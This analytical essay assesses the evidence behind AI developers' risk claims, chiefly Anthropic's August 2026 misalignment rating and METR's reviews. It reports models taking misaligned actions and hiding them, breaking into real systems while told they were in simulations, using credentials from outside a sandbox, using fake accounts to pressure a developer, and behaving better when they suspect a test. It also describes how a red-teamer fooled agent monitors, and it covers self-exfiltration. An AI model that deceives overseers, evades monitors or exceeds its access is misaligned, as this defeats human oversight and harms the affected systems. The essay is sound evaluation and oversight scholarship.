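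The scores also show what to fix. Anthropic could have rewritten its questionnaire in a day, but METR needed new, longer tasks, which are expensive to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports results from such tasks. It finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks.

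At that doubling rate, 12 hours in February would have grown to about 68 hours nine months later. Some of the gap between 27 and 68 hours may come from the choice of tasks, and the earlier estimate may have been too high. Either way, "12 hours" described a model's performance on one set of tasks, and the unit needs to include that set.

The matrix has no column for conflicts of interest, which matter a great deal here because all 16 respondents worked for the company whose policy their answers would affect. METR's October assessment would probably score well for method, but outsiders could not score its empirical basis with any confidence because Anthropic withheld so much of it. A matrix for AI evidence should probably have one column for who produced the number and another for who can check it.

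### Google DeepMind's statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

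A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

These apparently contradictory statements may both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work and only keeping the pace of research from falling. In that case, Google DeepMind would have a lot of automation but no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent models than the October figures covered.

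Comparing Google's steady trend with Anthropic's factor of two doesn't show that either company is ahead, because each uses its own index and baseline. METR's figure for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the only change is to include other developers' models. Both the October and November statements come from the company being assessed, but the October one deserves more weight on the question of pace because it is based on measurements, while the November one is an executive's judgement.

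### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

Developers have sometimes dealt with weak evidence by applying stricter safeguards unless they can show that a model doesn't need them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the relevant danger threshold, but it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Its policy at the time allowed the ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

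OpenAI made a similar decision that July. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated the product as having "High" biological capability and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, L the loss that safeguards would then prevent, and C their cost. Adding them is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, or

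p > C/L.

If the safeguards cost a hundredth of the loss they would prevent, they are worth adding when p is above 1%. Even if the evidence is so poor that p could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, the developer should add them, and more research into p would not change the decision. If the safeguards cost a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, which is inside that range, so better evidence becomes valuable.

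False alarms about biological weapons seem to do modest harm. Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a million conversations, that would mean 3,800 extra refusals, nearly all of them probably to people with innocent questions. Biologists are affected more than most users. The refusals and extra computing are still worth accepting if there is a real chance of preventing a catastrophe.

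Rules of this kind can create a false sense of safety, because a developer that has added a safeguard may stop checking whether it works. A developer that acts on weak evidence of danger still needs strong evidence that its safeguard works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed this only in its August report.

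### Safety margins

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, builds a similar idea into risk assessment. Developers who sign its safety chapter define risk tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decide which are acceptable. They must then leave a safety margin that allows for abilities improving after the test, tests understating what a model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around safeguards.

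The code doesn't set the size of the margin, and it would be hard to choose one number for every risk, but the spread of an estimate gives a starting point. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9, and the upper end of its interval was 2.8, about 1.47 times the estimate. If another interval had the same proportions, its estimate would have to be below about 1.36 (2/1.47) for the upper end to stay under a threshold of 2. The 1.97 that METR calculated from the private August report is far above that limit. The speed-up of at least 1.5 that, according to Mowshowitz, appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September is also above it.

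A margin also allows for delays in assessment. Anthropic warned investors in its first filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR published its review of the models of 15 July on 5 November, almost four months later, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double in less time than that.

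A wide margin also causes more false alarms. A company whose true speed-up was 1.4 would probably trigger a threshold of 1.36, even though it was well short of a doubling. Whether that matters depends on what the company has to do next. If it had to stop training new models, a false alarm could cost billions of dollars and let a less careful competitor take the lead. Staff would then have a strong motive to argue the estimate down, and the wide margin would be hard to keep.

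Under Anthropic's present policy, meeting the threshold leads to much less. The company plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to search it for threats, to do more security research and systematic alignment assessments, and to describe its progress in risk reports. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. A false alarm would therefore do Anthropic fairly little harm, so it could allow a generous margin, and could have declared the threshold met in August, when its own central estimate was just below two.

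## Misalignment assessments: Anthropic's August 2026 rating and its reviews

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic repeatedly rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low". In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low".

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
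| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

The April wording reflected Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Earlier versions of the model had also occasionally hidden what they were doing.

The August rating covers models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the new rating. But it reportedly acknowledged that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low", and changed the rating mainly because it had become less certain overall.

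### One word for two judgements

If that account is right, Anthropic's best estimate of the risk may hardly have changed, but the knowledge behind it had become weaker. Anthropic had only one word to express both the estimate and the strength of that knowledge. Some strength-of-knowledge schemes also combine the two, with a rule that moves a risk up a category when the evidence is poor.

A reader who sees the rating change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous, which would call for stronger safeguards, or Anthropic became less sure about them, which would call for better evidence.

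A one-word rating will confuse readers again if a later report returns to "very low", because the change could mean that Anthropic had built a safer model or only that it had better tests. A rating such as "risk: very low; strength of knowledge: weak, and weaker than in April" would avoid this confusion without disclosing anything secret.

### How Anthropic breaks the risk down

The August report is about a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, groups its eight pathways to harm into pairs:

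- A model holds back effort on safety research, or actively undermines it.
- It helps future misaligned models by planting flaws in code or by corrupting their training data.
- It copies itself to outside computers, or runs undetected on Anthropic's own.
- It interferes with other AI developers, or with major governments.

Anthropic considers three types of misalignment that could arise by accident in training. Known misalignment is the kind that people have already observed. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in particular ones. For each type, the expected harm is roughly

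chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

| Type | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low in combination with the harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with the chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

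Three of the report's eight claims are not in the table. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to judge and control them.

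*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the arguments for Claims 7 and 8 unsatisfying. The argument for Claim 7 is largely that Anthropic has thought hard about possible pathways, which cannot show that it has thought of them all. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to get a deliberate flaw past its monitoring, and that few people would have a motive to try.

The decomposition is useful because critics can challenge one factor at a time. But Anthropic rates the factors in words instead of numbers, so nobody can multiply them. Suppose "very low" in Claim 3 means 1% to 5%, and "somewhat low" in Claim 6 means 25% to 45%. The chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and that safeguards fail to stop it is then between 0.25% and 2.25%. Some people would call the first figure low and the second alarming. Cotra, who works at METR, complains that companies' claims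 about losing control of AI are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove.

### What depends on the first claim

Claim 1 doesn't appear in the formula, but most of the other ratings depend on it, because the arguments for them are much less reassuring if a misaligned model could avoid detection. Part of Anthropic's argument for Claim 2 is that it has seen no covert misalignment. For Claim 3, it argues that earlier models with similar training showed no severe, pervasive misalignment, and that its alignment assessment (tests and reviews that look for signs of misaligned aims) found none in the new models. Claim 4 relies on similar arguments. For Claim 5, Anthropic expects monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves.

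An example with invented figures shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any checks, that a model is severely misaligned. The checks catch 95% of misaligned models that can't hide their misalignment, and none of those that can. Well-aligned models always pass. Once a model is in use, safeguards stop 90% of misaligned models that can't hide their misalignment, and none of those that can.

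| After the model passes the checks | No misaligned model can hide | One misaligned model in five can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is misaligned | 0.55% | 2.6% |
| Chance that it is misaligned and safeguards would fail | 0.055% | 2.2% |

A 20% chance that Claim 1 is false makes the final risk 40 times as high. It raises the risk at two steps, because a model that can fool the checks can also fool the safeguards. In this example, 83% of the misaligned models that pass the checks are ones that can hide their misalignment. An assessor who calculated the safeguards' average failure rate separately (28%) and multiplied it by 2.6% would get 0.7%, about a third of the right answer.

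Even if more checks of the same kind caught every misaligned model that couldn't hide its misalignment, the chance of misalignment after a clean result would fall only from 2.6% to 2.2%. To reduce it further, Anthropic would need checks that work on models that try to hide misalignment, or better evidence that its models can't hide it.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. It considers each one enough to make unknown pervasive misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the four together enough to make it "very unlikely". But at least three of the four depend on noticing misbehaviour, so they could fail together. One is that models Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved in ways that were easy to spot. That may be weak evidence about a model that became misaligned by accident and had learned to be subtle. Anthropic became less confident in this argument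 after a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

One argument for Claim 4 doesn't rely on noticing misbehaviour. Anthropic lists everything a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe, and argues that current models aren't capable enough to do it all. This inability argument would hold even for a misaligned model that was good at hiding its aims, as long as it was bad at long, complicated plans.

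### When a clean record counts as evidence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. If a dog barks at every stranger, a quiet night is good evidence that no stranger came. The silence is much weaker evidence if the dog was asleep or the stranger knew how to keep it quiet.

An AI model's clean record is strong evidence only if misbehaviour would probably have shown up in the places the developer searched. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents did not meet this condition, because it missed a set of transcripts. The second search was wider. It scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

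Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again. This is a useful check, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would find all four only about 6% of the time. But these incidents were fairly easy to recognise. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real system during an exercise it had been told was a simulation with no internet connection, and Anthropic's summary gives no sign that Claude tried to conceal this from its overseers. The search could find most incidents like these but very few in which a model disguised what it did.

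A clean record can be more convincing if a model trying to do harm would have made repeated attempts. Anthropic argues that such a model would probably try many times, often where monitors could see it, and that the monitors would catch at least one attempt and staff would then stop it. If monitors had a 30% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten.

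This calculation fails if all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot, because the monitors would then miss every one. It is also less useful for irreversible harm. If a model copied itself to an outside computer on its first attempt, the relevant chance of detection would be 30%, not 97%. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible harm separately. It argues that the most likely forms are a model escaping or running undetected on Anthropic's systems, and that the company would probably stop these before they led to catastrophe.

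### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety, even when the developer has tested for the right problems. A model that suspects it is being tested can look safe without any skill at sabotage, simply by behaving well until it thinks the test is over.

Anthropic has reported signs of this in several models. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, and Upstox quotes Anthropic as finding that this had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, generally making it follow the rules more closely. Anthropic described the effects on the later Opus 4.8's behaviour as modest but considered the trend worth watching.

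Newer models make the problem harder to dismiss. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) that Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The UK's AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

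With a figure this high, only 40 of 1,000 test cases would show how the model behaves when it hasn't mentioned that it might be in a test. If it behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be about 7%. Those 40 cases may also be unusual, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better training, greater suspicion of being tested, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. More runs of the same tests won't settle this, but evidence from ordinary use would help, because a model has less reason to suspect a test there.

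Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI test that gave XenoSpectrum its headline, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude attacked real systems after being told that everything was simulated. A model that behaves well in alignment tests because it suspects they are tests might do serious damage in a real system that it mistakes for a test.

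### The four criteria applied to four claims

The Flage and Aven criteria give a rough idea of how strong the knowledge behind Anthropic's rating is. Like the pedigree scores for the staff survey, the grades below are only illustrative. They apply to the models of July 2026 and reflect what Anthropic and its reviewers have published since. The overall grade is the lowest of the individual grades, as in the stricter version of the method.

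| Criterion | Claim 1: no strong covert capabilities | Claim 2: little harm from known misalignment | Claim 3: unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely | Claim 5: safeguards would probably work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Assumptions | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Expert agreement | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
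| Overall | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

For Claim 1, the main weakness is that nobody has a settled way to measure how well a model could deceive its overseers. There are plenty of test results, but a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on the tests. METR also thinks the July models' capabilities were limited, which is why agreement is rated "moderate".

Claim 2 has the best support because the misbehaviour is documented and people can read and debate the transcripts. The data would deserve a higher grade if Anthropic had reviewed the AISI incident with Mythos 5 before publishing the risk report, but in September it was still planning that review.

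People have also disagreed about what the incidents mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, including that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet but leaves open why it then broke into other people's systems.

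Claim 3 is weak on three of the four criteria. Researchers have a poor understanding of how training produces hidden aims, and the argument assumes that new models resemble old ones and that misaligned models would reveal their misalignment. METR's reviewers did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. The grade for data is "moderate" because Anthropic has done a lot of testing, though evaluation awareness makes the results hard to interpret.

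Claim 5 is rated "weak" only because METR rated the monitoring lower than Anthropic's public evidence would suggest. A reader of only the public report could reasonably have graded the claim "moderate". A strength-of-knowledge rating can therefore depend on how much of the evidence the rater has seen, and raters should state that amount beside the grade.

The severe rule gives three of the four claims the same overall grade, but their separate grades suggest different remedies. Anthropic could strengthen the evidence for Claim 5 within months by letting outsiders attack its monitoring and by publishing more of the results. Strengthening the evidence for Claim 1 requires a science of measuring deception, which doesn't exist yet. A company with a deadline will probably work on Claim 5 first, although more of the argument depends on Claim 1.

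### Which assumptions matter most

The entries in this assumption-deviation table are illustrative too.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Likelihood | Effect on the estimate | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model can't hide from oversight | It deliberately does badly on tests and conceals its plans | Low in July 2026, but rising | Large, because it weakens Claims 2 to 5 together | Weak |
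| Models behave in tests as they do in use | They recognise tests and behave better | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| A misaligned model would try many times | It waits for one good opportunity | Moderate | Large for irreversible harm, small otherwise | Weak |
| New models resemble earlier ones | Abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

The second assumption is the most likely to fail, since Anthropic has already seen its models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Its failure would have only a moderate effect because the company has other evidence, including from the models' behaviour in real use and from interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. This evidence may reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss.

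The first assumption is probably more important, even though it was less likely to be false in July. If it is false, real use and internal monitoring also become less informative. The estimate of how likely it is to be false will also go out of date soonest, because developers are trying to improve planning and reasoning, and a model could use both to deceive them.

Anthropic acknowledges most of this in the report, which lists four limitations at the end. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, they might have context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than it expects, they might change suddenly with scale, and they might have more evaluation awareness than it has noticed. In strength-of-knowledge terms, these limitations concern the assumptions behind Claims 1, 3 and 4. Listing them is honest, but someone who reads only the one-word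 rating doesn't learn that the first limitation casts doubt on the rating's central claim.

The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review might catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it adds little evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy, because a misaligned model that was good at hiding its misalignment would presumably also write a helpful review.

### METR's October review

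In October 2026 METR published an outside review by Jurkovic and colleagues of this part of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well.

METR's agreement depends on the model's limited abilities. If a model can't carry out a long and complicated act of sabotage, the risk is low whether or not it is misaligned and whether or not the monitors work, but only while those limits last. Agreement based on the alignment training or the safeguards might have carried over better to the next, more capable model. METR later found that time horizons on software tasks double in under four months, which suggests that an argument from limited ability could soon stop holding.

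Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have led to a "low" rating even when the risk was higher, the rating is hardly evidence that the risk is low. METR's own view of the models' abilities supported the rating better than much of Anthropic's argument did.

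Some of their concern came from examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reason not to publish details of monitoring gaps, since attackers could exploit them and future models might learn about them in training. But a company can say that its monitoring has significant gaps without describing them. If it withholds the examples without saying so, the public version makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

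METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers had only the internal report and couldn't inspect the monitoring themselves. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but say they didn't change any of their conclusions.

### How the earlier reviews differed

METR had seen more of the evidence a year earlier, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. An internal team at Anthropic also reviewed the pilot report, and Anthropic (2025) asked both sets of reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. This is a helpful safeguard because readers can't tell whether a company has hidden a passage for security or to protect its reputation.

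The pilot was also an easier case, with three main claims and less capable models. It repeatedly raised the question of whether deception could be distorting its assessment of the models, which Claim 1 of the August report is meant to settle.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved the report in places. The main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, because METR doubted that the tests would have caught a misaligned model, given the model's evaluation awareness. Reviewers of the August report had much the same doubt seven months later.

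METR's May report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concerned "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. It is harder for one company to influence a comparison of four, and such a comparison can show whether a weakness is common to the industry. But the assessment covered only 16 February to 16 March, before Mythos 5 existed in its released form.

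As part of this work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher played a misbehaving model and, according to METR (2026), disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If they had, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

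This test is better evidence than a clean record because someone was actively trying to get past the monitors. It also shows that the safeguards depend on models having to write out their plans where a monitor can read them. They work well against such models, but one that could plan without writing, or could disguise its plans, would be closer to the position of the METR researcher. The test therefore supports Claim 5 only if Claim 1 is true.

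### How independent METR is

Readers can give more weight to METR's agreement with Anthropic if METR was free to disagree. Its October review and its review of the February report on automated research both include criticism. But METR depends on companies for access, and a reviewer that expects to need access again has a reason to avoid conflict.

Anthropic's right to veto the October review was a particular problem. If a company can block a review, readers may see only the reviews it can tolerate. They then can't infer much from the absence of a hostile review, just as they can't infer much from the clean record of a model that can hide its mistakes. There is no sign that Anthropic used its veto against METR, but readers might not have found out if it had.

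The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. For the assessments of automated research published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

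Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR's position is weaker, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR has only the access that Anthropic agrees to give it. People who work in a company's offices every day may also come to share its assumptions, even without pressure. But outsiders who see only a finished report can't find what it leaves out. The October review had this problem, so closer access is probably worth some loss of independence.

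Cotra answers that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgement and notice if they are too friendly to the companies. This would reduce the need to trust METR, but Anthropic's redactions in November limited how much METR could publish. Readers also still have to trust the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had revealed and found it moderately reassuring, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Reviewers with employee-like access can test that assumption if they may also report which evidence they asked for and didn't get.
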